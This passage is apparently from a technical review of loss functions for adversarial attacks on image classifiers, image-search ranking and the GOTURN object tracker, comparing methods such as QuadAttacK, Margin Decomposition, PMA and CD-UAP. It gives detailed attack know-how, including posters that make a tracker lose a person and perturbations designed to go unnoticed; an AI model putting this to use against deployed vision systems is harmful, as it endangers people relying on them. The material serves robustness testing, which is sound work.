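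Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) made the broadest comparison in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, analysing one existing method and 19 new ones for accuracy, speed and stability.

*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) ran 20 steps of non-targeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and recorded how often the model classified images of each class as each other class. The model often confused the six animal classes with one another, but it almost never classified images from the four vehicle classes as animals. The paper presents this as evidence that robust models separate broad categories well, but non-targeted attacks tend to stay near the true class anyway. A set loss aimed at the other group would test the claim directly.

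### Controlling the top of the ranking

Some systems use a classifier's top five labels instead of only the first. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) points out that changing the first label needn't change the rest of the list. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) measured how far successful attacks on ResNet-50 pushed the true label down the ranking.

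| Attack | Success rate | True label still in top five | Average rank of true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 30 steps | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 1,000 steps | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| Non-targeted PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |

More steps made the Carlini and Wagner attack worse on this measure, because it used the extra steps to shrink the change to the image. Zhang and Wu point to the different losses, but the size of the change is an obvious alternative explanation. In their targeted tests, PGD's changes had a Euclidean length of about 14, while those of the 1,000-step Carlini and Wagner attack had a length of about 0.5.

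An ordered top-$k$ attack succeeds only if the model's first $k$ labels are the attacker's chosen classes, in the chosen order. With $k = 1$, this is an ordinary targeted attack. A larger $k$ fixes more of the ranking but doesn't constrain the exact scores or the order of the remaining classes.

Zhang and Wu extended the margin loss to targets $t_1, \ldots, t_k$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(0,\; \max_{j \notin \{t_1, \ldots, t_i\}} z_j - z_{t_i}\right)$$

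The margin version has been compared with "adversarial distillation", which sets a target probability for every class. The chosen classes get the highest values in the right order, and the other classes get low values that depend on how similar their names are in meaning to those of the chosen classes. The attack then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ from these targets. Because it specifies a value for every class, this loss is closer to a targeted loss than the margin version is.

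The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and five random targets per image. With nine trial weights and 30 steps for each, the margin loss succeeded on 29.3% of attempts against ResNet-50 and distillation on 80.7%. With 1,000 steps, both always succeeded, and the average change had a length of 2.16 for the margin loss and 1.35 for distillation. Distillation's advantage is therefore mostly speed and a smaller change. The margin loss's success also depended on the targets. With 30 steps, it succeeded on 93% of images when the targets were the five labels with the highest scores on the clean image, and on 13.4% when they were the five with the lowest.

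The cat photograph can illustrate a weakness that Paniagua and colleagues identify in the margin loss. Suppose the required order is truck, then ship. The loss starts at 3 + 4 = 7 and pushes both logits up equally. Raising truck by 3 and ship by 1 lowers the loss to 3, but so does raising truck by 1 and ship by 3, which puts ship ahead of truck. The loss reaches zero only when no target trails a class that should rank below it, so its minimum is correct. Before reaching that minimum, however, the attack can undo an order that already holds and then need extra steps to restore it.

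QuadAttacK, their alternative, relies on a classifier's last layer being linear, so requiring one logit to exceed another puts a linear constraint on the features entering that layer. At each step, the attack solves a quadratic program to find the nearest features that satisfy all the constraints by a small margin. It then changes the image to bring its features closer to that solution. The researchers say this removes the need for a surrogate loss, although the distance between the image's features and the solution effectively serves as one.

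With ten ordered targets, one weight and 60 steps on DenseNet-121, the margin loss succeeded on 13.9% of attempts, distillation on 51.1% and QuadAttacK on 99.6%. QuadAttacK still succeeded on 91.8% with 20 targets.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) moved the optimisation from the features to the image. Its method, RisingAttacK, approximates the logits near the current image as linear functions of the pixels and looks for the smallest change that produces the required order. The table gives success rates with 60 steps, averaged over five random lists of targets per image.

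| Model | 5 targets: QuadAttacK | RisingAttacK | 20 targets: QuadAttacK | RisingAttacK | 30 targets: QuadAttacK | RisingAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 98.1% | 0% | 40.7% |
| ViT-B | 99.8% | 57.1% | 78.3% | 98.6% | 32.7% | 95.3% |
| DEiT-B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.6% | 6.4% | 51.5% |

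RisingAttacK is clearly stronger than QuadAttacK with 30 targets, but it takes 43 seconds per image on ViT-B, compared with 5 for QuadAttacK. The paper's claim that RisingAttacK wins consistently rests on a combined score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B with five targets, this score is 1.76 to 1 in RisingAttacK's favour, even though its success rate is 43 percentage points lower. For a tester who cares about success, the two measures are more useful separately.

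### Reordering search results

Image search poses a similar problem without class labels. The model maps the query image and each candidate image to points in a common space, then ranks the candidates by their distance from the query. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) describes attacks that raise or lower the absolute rank of chosen candidates. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead describes an attack that alters the query so that chosen candidates appear in a particular order relative to one another.

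Their loss adds up one term for each pair of candidates. If candidate $A$ should come before $B$, the term is

$$\max\left(0,\; d(q, A) - d(q, B)\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the query $q$. Five candidates give ten such terms. A second loss, with an adjustable weight, keeps the candidates near the top of the list.

Some orders are impossible. For example, if three candidates lie on a straight line, no query can be nearest to one end and furthest from the middle. Zhou and colleagues therefore report Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 0 means half the pairs are right, which is what a random order gives on average.

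They ran 10,000 white-box attacks per setting, each trying to put candidates from the top of the original list into a randomly chosen order. With five candidates and a budget of 4/255, $\tau$ reached 0.412 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 0.448 on Stanford Online Products, so 71% and 72% of pairs were in the chosen order. With 25 candidates, the attack could bias the order but rarely control it, and $\tau$ reached only 0.149 and 0.200 even with a budget of 16/255.

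### Flat regions

A loss with a maximum or minimum in it may have a flat region, where its gradient is zero. This is harmless where the attack has already succeeded, but elsewhere it prevents the attack from starting. Suppose a tester maximises $\max(0, P_S - 2/3)$ to reward the model for favouring vehicles. On the cat photograph $P_S$ is 0.047, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. Minimising $\max(0, 2/3 - P_S)$ serves the same aim, but this loss starts at 0.62 and has a nonzero gradient until $P_S$ reaches 2/3. Wiyatno and Xu's loss for shrinking a tracker's box has a harmful flat region wherever the predicted box is at least as large as the true one.

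Plotting the loss and the success rate at every step makes the fault visible.

| Condition | Loss curve | Success curve |
|---|---|---|
| Working attack | Improves | Rises, perhaps after a delay |
| Flat region before success | Constant from the first step | Stays at zero |
| Flat region after success | Improves, then constant | Rises, then stays high |
| Attribute misses the failure | Improves | Stays low, or rises and then falls |

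The curves should show individual images as well as the average. If half the images start in a flat region, the other half can still improve the average loss, and the success rate will level off at about 50%, as it would if the model were robust on the rest. Counting the images whose gradient is zero at the first step distinguishes flat regions from robustness. Random starts help only when some of them land outside the flat region, and then the attack on the same image will succeed on some runs and make no progress on others. Rounding can produce the same curves, so a tester who finds zero gradients needs to check both the loss formula and the scale of the logits.

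### Attributes that miss the failure

An attribute can also move as intended without producing the failure, as in the search attack. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for five candidates on Stanford Online Products, with a budget of 4/255, as they raised the weight of the loss that keeps the candidates near the top. Positions start at zero, so the candidates' average position before the attack is 2.

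| Weight | Pairs in the chosen order | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 973.9 |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 89.8 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| 100 | 79.8% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 58.3% | 2.9 |

With a weight of zero, the attack gets almost every pair right but moves the products so far down the list that few shoppers would see them. In the researchers' curves for Fashion-MNIST with a weight of 10, the total loss falls while the loss for the candidates' position rises sharply and then levels off. Some curves have a sawtooth shape because one step improves the order but worsens the position, and the next does the reverse.

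The black-box attack uses a score closer to the real goal: a pair counts as wrong if either candidate drops out of the visible results. The effect of a larger perturbation budget depends on how many results are visible. In one test with five candidates, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score from 0.283 to 0.368 when the whole list counted, but reduced it from 0.283 to 0.152 when only the first 50 results counted. A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, because it still allows every smaller change. The drop must therefore come from the attack's search for a perturbation.

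Wiyatno and Xu had the same problem with a loss that enlarged a tracker's box. The person was still visible inside the larger area, so the tracker recovered. The solution is to choose another attribute or add a term for the part of the failure that the original loss leaves out.

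## Hybrid losses

Hybrid losses are weighted sums of several terms. In some, every term is adversarial. An attack on the cat photograph might combine a pull towards "ship" with a push away from "cat". Other hybrids combine an adversarial term with a penalty for visible change, as Carlini and Wagner did with their distance term. Adversarial terms may favour different wrong answers, so an attack with poorly chosen weights may still cause a misclassification. A penalty for visible change is lowest on the unaltered image, so it opposes the attack throughout, and too large a weight leaves the image unchanged. Tests with a fixed perturbation budget can usually omit a distance penalty, because PGD's projection already enforces the limit.

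### When the terms disagree

The gradient of a hybrid loss is the weighted sum of its terms' gradients. Suppose an attack raises the sum of two terms that have these gradients at three pixels:

| Pixel | First term | Second term | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Sum, weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With a per-pixel budget, PGD moves each pixel a full step in the direction set by the sign of its weighted gradient sum, even when that sum is close to zero. Pixel 1 moves up with equal weights and down when the second weight is 3. Changing the weights therefore changes how many pixels each term controls. The attack can also stall where the weighted gradients cancel, even if the model still answers correctly.

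Only the ratio of the weights affects PGD's steps, but a good ratio is hard to guess because the terms' gradients can differ greatly in size. On the cat photograph, cross-entropy has a slope of −0.304 on the cat logit and the margin has a slope of −1. With equal weights, the slopes add to −1.304, mostly from the margin. If all the logits were ten times as large, cross-entropy would contribute only 0.000045, and the hybrid's slope would be almost the same as the margin's.

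Testers often try several weights on a small set of images and keep the best. Some attacks change the weights on a schedule, as SegPGD does for correctly and incorrectly classified pixels. In others, the model's current output determines the weights.

### Cross-entropy inside the margin

The logit margin looks like a single loss, but it is also a hybrid. For the true class $y$ and its strongest rival $r$,

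$$z_r - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_r$$

because each log-probability is a logit minus the same quantity, $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, which cancels out. The first term on the right is non-targeted cross-entropy. The second is targeted cross-entropy for the rival with its sign reversed, so that raising it pulls the output towards that class. Xie and colleagues describe the margin as the sum of the two. On the cat photograph, the terms are 0.362 and −1.362, and their sum is −1, the margin given earlier.

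The identity also holds if any other class replaces the rival. The Hot/Cold attack, an early hybrid, uses a "hot" class that the attacker chooses. With equal weights, its loss is non-targeted cross-entropy plus a term that favours that class. If the hot class is "ship", the loss starts at −4 on the cat photograph. Like targeted DLR, it can become positive while the model predicts "dog".

The probability margin, $p_r - p_y$, combines the same two gradients with different weights. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

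$$\nabla(p_r - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_r\,\nabla(\log p_r)$$

On the cat photograph, the weights are 0.696 for the non-targeted part and 0.256 for the targeted part. The table shows how fast each loss rises with each logit.

| Loss | Cat (true) | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted cross-entropy | −0.304 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Pull towards "dog" | −0.696 | 0.744 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
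| Plain sum: logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum: probability margin | −0.390 | 0.369 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

Cross-entropy pushes dog up about 7 times as hard as truck, and the probability margin about 24 times as hard. The probability margin concentrates more on the rival as a successful attack progresses. When the model is very confident, its ratio of the push on dog to the push on truck is about twice that of cross-entropy. When cat and dog are equally probable, the push on truck and ship is zero, and the gradient points in the same direction as the logit margin's. The attack can therefore explore several wrong classes early on and concentrate on one as it nears the boundary, without a preset schedule.

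Carlini and Wagner tested a targeted version of the loss in 2016, and Sriramanan and colleagues used the non-targeted version in 2020. Xie and colleagues later presented the loss as new.

### Imbalanced gradients

A margin can fail because its two terms pull in opposite directions and the stronger one leads away from any error. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, illustrate this with a two-class model that has a single input value, $x$. The attack starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction. These logits have the same shape as their example:

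$$z_1 = \min(1.5,\; 1.2 - 1.5x), \qquad z_2 = -x$$

| $x$ | $z_1$ (true) | $z_2$ | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Class 2 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Class 1 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | Class 1 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.7 | Class 1 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −2 | −0.2 | Class 1 |

At $x = 0$, moving right lowers $z_1$ at a rate of 1.5 and $z_2$ at a rate of 1. The margin therefore rises at a rate of 0.5, and the attack moves right until it reaches the limit, where the model is still correct. An attack that only raises $z_2$ moves left and succeeds.

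This conflict can occur separately at every pixel of an image. To measure it, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms' gradients have opposite signs and divide them into those where the true-class term is stronger and those where the rival's term is stronger. They add up the size of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure robustness. One of their models was 11 and 34 percentage points more robust than two others, despite having a higher ratio than both.

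A more direct check is to run PGD on the rival class's logit alone. This worked better than attacking the full margin on four defences with high ratios, but worse on a model with ordinary adversarial training.

Label smoothing is one cause of the imbalance. It trains a model to give the true class less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to flatten the gradients of the wrong logits. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. On an undefended model, label smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but their attack still reduced it to zero. On an adversarially trained model, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell from 44.70% to 44.54% under their attack, so the apparent gain came entirely from the weakness of PGD.

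### Attacking one term at a time

Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it uses only one term of the margin, raising the rival class's logit on some runs and lowering the true class's logit on others. It uses the full margin for the remaining 80 steps. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and shrinks towards zero.

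They tested it on 17 CIFAR-10 defences. The table gives robust accuracy for the six they consider susceptible to imbalanced gradients and for one model with standard adversarial training. The third column gives the lowest result from four other non-targeted attacks, including PGD and APGD with the DLR loss. The last column gives the result from a version of APGD that uses the DLR loss to target each wrong class in turn and takes far more steps.

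| Defence | PGD | Best of four attacks | Margin Decomposition | DLR, every class targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 37.53% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 37.29% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 38.55% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 35.94% |
| Max-margin training | 47.96% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.72% |
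| Jacobian regularisation | 19.36% | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.58% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.52% |

Margin Decomposition beat the four other attacks on all 17 models, by 2.0 to 6.4 points on the first six and by 0.5 to 2.0 on the rest. On the worst cases, more computation did not make up the difference. PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps still left the adversarial interpolation model with 70.70% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

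The last column suggests that the two-stage attack solves only part of the problem. On the adversarial interpolation model, targeting every class lowered robust accuracy by another 7.5 points. When Ma and colleagues targeted every class with their two-stage loss, the result was within 0.1 points of targeted DLR on 13 of the 17 models. Its clearest advantages were 1.5 points on the bilateral training model and 1.1 points on the sensible training model. Trying different target classes therefore also avoids much of the imbalance, but it takes more computation.

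The staged loss also improved SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. It raised the success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points on three of the defences, again on 1,000 images.

### Alternating between losses

The two stages might help for a simpler reason: changing the loss partway through a run moves the search out of a place where it has stalled. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with ordinary losses. Their attack runs 50 PGD steps on cross-entropy, then 50 more from the resulting image on the margin or DLR loss. On all 25 robust models they tested, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, cross-entropy followed by the margin beat 100 steps on the best single loss by 0.4 to 2.6 points.

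They also compared this with other ways of combining the same two losses. The table shows their results averaged over the 15 CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps in every row.

| Use of the 100 steps | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 58.47% |
| Margin throughout | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum, two sets of weights | 57.09% and 56.87% |
| 50 steps on each, both starting from the clean image | 56.08% |
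| Margin for 50 steps, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin | 55.80% |

The weighted sum was hardly better than the margin loss alone, whereas two separate half-length runs gained almost a point. With a weighted sum, the attack follows only one path, and if that path fails, there is no second run with either loss. Alternating the losses was better still, but only with cross-entropy first. This makes sense if the early steps benefit from raising the scores of all the wrong classes and the last steps need a loss that matches the success criterion.

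The paper tests two sums of cross-entropy and the margin loss, with weights of one quarter and three quarters, but it probably reverses their labels. On the model where the losses differed most, cross-entropy left 66.67% robust accuracy and the margin left 60.40%. The sum labelled three-quarters margin left 63.88%, while the sum labelled one-quarter margin left 60.86%, which is closer to the margin's result. The same pattern appears on other models where cross-entropy was much weaker.

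Alternating between the margin and DLR losses brought no benefit because the two are too similar. On the models tested, results stayed within 0.1 points of the better single loss. Antoniou and colleagues observed that the distance between successive images shrinks as a single-loss attack converges, but jumps when the loss changes. They take this as a sign of a wider search.

The paper's two-dimensional illustration is less useful. With the printed numbers, no change within the stated budget causes an error, and the closest wrong class still trails the correct one by 0.12. The illustration therefore doesn't show the margin loss failing where cross-entropy succeeds, which was its purpose.

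Antoniou and colleagues suggest that Margin Decomposition may succeed because it switches losses, rather than because it balances gradients. They used cross-entropy, the margin and DLR in turn, with Margin Decomposition's step-size schedule. Each of these losses contains both the true and the wrong logits, so any imbalance should affect all three. Their attack was still stronger than Margin Decomposition on 13 of 15 models, mostly by less than 0.3 points, which shows that switching is enough on ordinary robust models. However, none of these models is among the six that Ma and colleagues found susceptible to imbalanced gradients, so the comparison doesn't test the explanation where imbalance was most severe.

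### A term that fades out

The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack of Sriramanan and colleagues changes the loss gradually. It maximises

$$L = p_r - p_y + \lambda \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert^2$$

where $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the model's probabilities for the clean and altered images. In a 100-step attack, $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls by 2 per step, so it reaches zero after 25 steps and the rest of the run uses the probability margin alone.

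At its starting weight, the extra term dominates as soon as the probabilities have moved a little. In the earlier example, where the cat photograph has reached 0.60 for cat and 0.33 for dog, the dog probability has risen by about 0.074. The extra term then pushes it up with a strength of $2 \times 50 \times 0.074$, or 7.4, compared with 1 for the margin. The two would be equal at a $\lambda$ of about 7, which the schedule reaches around step 22.

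In a long attack, the weight on the extra term should fade to zero, because that term rewards any change in the predicted probabilities, including a shift from dog to truck that brings the model no closer to an error. The final steps then optimise only the remaining loss, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

Sriramanan and colleagues broke down the gains on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy after a single run.

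| Loss | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.70% | 55.61% |
| Logit margin | 55.04% | 54.19% |
| Probability margin | 54.87% | 53.94% |
| Probability margin and distance term | 54.96% | 53.73% |
| Full attack | 54.95% | 53.29% |

Most of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from switching to a margin loss. The distance term and the remaining changes add 0.65 points with 100 steps and nothing with 10 steps, where the distance term's weight stayed constant. Sriramanan and colleagues credit the 100-step gain partly to reducing this weight during the attack and partly to random starts that move every pixel by the full budget.

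Across ten CIFAR-10 defences, a single run of the full attack was stronger than PGD on cross-entropy by 2.1 to 5.4 points, and stronger than the best of three more advanced non-targeted attacks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, was usually second and took about six times as long.

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that this attack may also owe its strength to its changing loss, whose weights differ at each of the first 25 steps, but they say this needs further experiments. When both attacks used the same step-size schedule, their three-loss attack was stronger on 11 of 15 models, equal on two and slightly weaker on two.

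### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack (PMA) combines the probability margin with Margin Decomposition's two stages. It starts at a random point within the budget. The first 25 of its 100 steps use only one term of the margin, either raising the rival's probability or lowering the true class's, and the other 75 use the full margin. The step size again starts at twice the budget and shrinks during each stage.

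The choice of term alternates between runs, but the main tests use only one run. By the paper's numbering, that run begins by lowering the true class's probability. The gradient of $-p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of cross-entropy, so the two have the same sign at every pixel. In effect, the attack uses cross-entropy for 25 steps and the probability margin for 75, which is very close to the alternation that Antoniou and colleagues proposed.

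The tests covered the 29 leaderboard models described earlier, which include convolutional networks and vision transformers. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table averages robust accuracy over the models for each dataset. Every attack except AutoAttack used 100 steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10 models | CIFAR-100, 8 models | ImageNet, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
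| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.55% | 41.14% | 56.66% |
| PGD, DLR | 68.64% | 38.36% | 56.25% |
| PGD, logit margin | 68.58% | 38.21% | 55.63% |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.26% | 37.74% | 54.28% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.65% | 37.14% | 53.85% |
| Margin Decomposition | 67.60% | 37.05% | 53.93% |
| PMA | 67.48% | 36.98% | 53.66% |
| AutoAttack | 67.40% | 36.82% | 53.54% |

PMA was the strongest 100-step attack on every model, but it always led the next best by less than 0.2 points. The loss explains only part of its advantage. In the two-stage attack, replacing the logit margin with the probability margin gains only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Moving from plain PGD on the probability margin to PMA gains 0.6 to 0.8 points, which could come from the change of loss, the step-size schedule or both.

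The balance between the two probabilities matters little. When Xie and colleagues multiplied the rival's probability by weights from 0.5 to 1.5 on six models, the results varied by at most about 0.3 points for PMA and 0.6 for plain PGD. Equal weights were best or nearly best for PMA, while plain PGD did slightly better with 0.75. Splitting the 100 steps into five shorter runs made PMA weaker on all six models.

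PMA's main advantage is that it takes much less compute than AutoAttack. AutoAttack uses 4,900 steps per image, and on one ImageNet model it took 22,328 seconds, about 31 times as long as PMA's 718. The paper claims that PMA surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but in its results PMA is ahead by 0.03 points on two and tied on the third. AutoAttack was stronger on the other 26 models, by up to 0.37 points. A tester who needs a stronger attack than PMA alone can add APGD with DLR on nine target classes. The combination was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took a quarter of the time.

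These figures are not final, since adding 16 other attacks to PMA brought robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 0.07 and 0.99 points below the AutoAttack results. The largest drop, from 68.06% to 67.07%, was on a defence that mixes the outputs of two classifiers.

### A million images

Because PMA is fast, Xie and colleagues could also test five leading ImageNet models on a much larger set of images. They took about three million captioned images from the web, removed placeholders and meaningless icons, and filtered out statistical outliers, leaving one million. Because these images have no ImageNet labels, they measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

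Relative robustness was above 59% on the standard ImageNet images and below 19% on the new ones, and the models' ranking changed. On the new images, PMA gave figures 3.6 to 11.9 points lower than PGD on cross-entropy did, so the choice of attack mattered more here than on the leaderboard.

The number of images can't explain the drop, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. A random sample of 10,000 images measures a share near 17% to within about 0.7 points, and AutoAttack left 16.3 to 17.6% on a sample of that size. The difference must come from the kind of images. Many web images show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the model's original answer may be a guess that is easy to change. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and ran a further test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, where PMA was again the strongest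 attack. The million-image result shows that robustness on ImageNet doesn't carry over to arbitrary web images, but it is weaker evidence of how often these models would fail on objects they were trained to recognise.

### Fooling some classes and sparing others

In the hybrids so far, the terms are different routes to the same failure. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, combine terms with opposite goals. They look for a universal perturbation, a single change that an attacker can add to any image. It must make the model misclassify images from chosen classes while leaving its answers on all other classes intact, so that the failure is harder to notice. The loss is

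$$L = \alpha L_{\text{fool}} + \beta L_{\text{spare}}$$

with the first term computed on images from the attacked classes and the second on images from the rest.

The second term is essential. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues attacked five of the 100 classes. Before the attack, the model was 65.2% accurate on those five and 70.4% accurate on the others. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

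| Images used to build the perturbation | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Attacked classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked classes only | 1 and 0 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| All classes in their natural proportions | 1 and 1 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| All classes in their natural proportions | 19 and 1 | 48.2 | 19.4 |
| Half from the attacked classes, half from the rest | 1 and 1 | 48.8 | 17.3 |

Without the second term, a perturbation built only from the five attacked classes damages the other 95 almost as badly. When a loss sums over many examples, the number of examples of each kind also weights the terms. With all classes in their natural proportions, equal weights therefore favor sparing images over fooling them, because there are 19 times as many images to spare. Setting $\alpha$ to 19 corrects this. Drawing half of each batch from the attacked classes also corrects it, and spared the other classes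 slightly better.

The conflict also depends on which classes the attacker chooses. On a CIFAR-10 model, attacking birds, deer and frogs lowered accuracy on those classes by 79.3 points and on the other seven by 21.4. Attacking the first seven classes lowered accuracy on them by 81.3 points and on the remaining three (horses, ships and trucks) by only 4.7. This is probably because a perturbation that makes every image look like a horse, ship or truck to the model satisfies both terms of the loss.

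Zhang and colleagues summarise each result as the difference between the two drops, which can hide the trade-off. On another CIFAR-10 model, attacking cars, cats and dogs produced drops of 78.6 points for those classes and 14.7 for the rest, a difference of 63.9. Attacking the first seven classes gave a similar difference of 66.1, but from drops of 69.2 and 3.1 points. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would much prefer the second result, so a tester should report both drops.

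## An experiment comparing the four families on an object tracker

Wiyatno and Xu compared all four families on their tracker posters, changing the loss while keeping the victim model and the scenes the same.

### How the tracker follows a person

The victim model was GOTURN, a neural network from 2016 that follows an object from one video frame to the next. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) classes it as a regression-based tracker, which predicts the coordinates of a bounding box directly. The survey's other group, classification-based trackers, includes SiamRPN++.

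GOTURN handles each new frame as follows.

1. Take the last box, of width $w$ and height $h$.
2. Cut a region of $2w$ by $2h$ around that box out of the previous frame. This crop, the template, shows what the object looks like.
3. Cut the same region out of the new frame. This crop is the search area.
4. Resize both crops to 227 by 227 pixels and pass them through the network.
5. Read off four numbers between 0 and 1, which give the left, top, right and bottom edges of the new box as fractions of the search area.

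If the person hasn't moved, the correct output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75). The network's only input is the two crops, so an error in one frame carries over to the next. If the box drifts from the person onto a poster, the next search area is centred on the poster, and the next template shows the poster as the object to follow.

### Measuring the damage

The study measures the overlap between the predicted box $p$ and the true box $b$ as the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

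$$\text{IoU}(p, b) = \frac{A(p \cap b)}{A(p) + A(b) - A(p \cap b)}$$

Here $A$ is area. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by half a width, have an overlap of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

Adversarial strength is the tracker's average overlap when the scene contains an ordinary poster minus its average overlap when the scene contains the adversarial one. The subtraction removes errors the tracker makes without any attack. A strength of 0 means the poster had no effect, and the highest possible value is the tracker's normal overlap. Wiyatno and Xu observed that at about 0.2, the tracker's box grew less accurate in front of the poster but returned to the person afterwards. Above 0.4, the tracker consistently lost the person for the rest of the sequence.

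These observations are needed because the average doesn't show whether the tracker recovered. Suppose the normal overlap is 0.7 over 20 frames. One poster has no effect for eight frames, then makes the tracker lose the person permanently, which gives a strength of 0.42. Another lowers the overlap to 0.2 for 18 frames, after which the tracker recovers fully. Its strength is higher, at 0.45, even though only the first poster made the tracker lose the person.

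### The six losses

The attack minimises each loss. The values below are for a person who has moved slightly to the right, with a true box of (0.30, 0.25, 0.80, 0.75) and a predicted box of (0.28, 0.26, 0.76, 0.74). The names are descriptive labels for losses that appear as symbols in the paper.

| Loss | Formula | Value | Outputs that minimise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | $-\lVert p - b \rVert_1$ | −0.08 | Those furthest from the true box |
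| Targeted, corner | $\lVert p - (0, 0.9, 0.1, 1) \rVert_1$ | 1.84 | One small box at the bottom left |
| Targeted, stay-put | $\lVert p - (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75) \rVert_1$ | 0.06 | The person's previous position |
| Targeted, fill | $\lVert p - (0, 0, 1, 1) \rVert_1$ | 1.04 | The whole search area |
| Guided, shrink | $\min(A(p) - A(b),\; 0)$ | −0.02 | Any box with no area |
| Guided, grow (as printed) | $\max(A(p) - A(b),\; 0)$ | 0 | Any box no larger than the true one |

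The first four losses add up the absolute errors of the four coordinates, as the researchers did when training GOTURN. The non-targeted loss therefore pushes each edge further in the direction of its existing error. In the example, it moves the left and right edges to the left, the top edge down and the bottom edge up. In another scene, the errors may have the opposite signs. Because a single poster has to work in every scene, some of these pushes cancel out, which could explain the "weak guidance" that the researchers attribute to non-targeted losses. The shrink loss instead pulls all four edges inwards in every scene where it has a gradient.

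### The sign of the grow loss

The last row of the table doesn't match the paper's description of the loss as encouraging the predicted area to grow. The published version and a second rendering of the paper print the same formula, and the paper's update rule moves the poster against the gradient, so the attack does minimise the loss. Minimising $\max(A(p) - A(b), 0)$ shrinks an oversized box until it matches the true area, and never makes a box larger.

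| Loss | Predicted box smaller than the true one | Predicted box larger |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, as printed | Shrinks the box | Zero gradient |
| Grow, as printed | Zero gradient | Shrinks the box |
| Grow, with a minus sign in front | Zero gradient | Enlarges the box |

The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the posters made with this loss enlarged the tracker's boxes, which the printed version would not do. Putting a minus sign in front of the formula would also make the loss an exact mirror image of the shrink loss.

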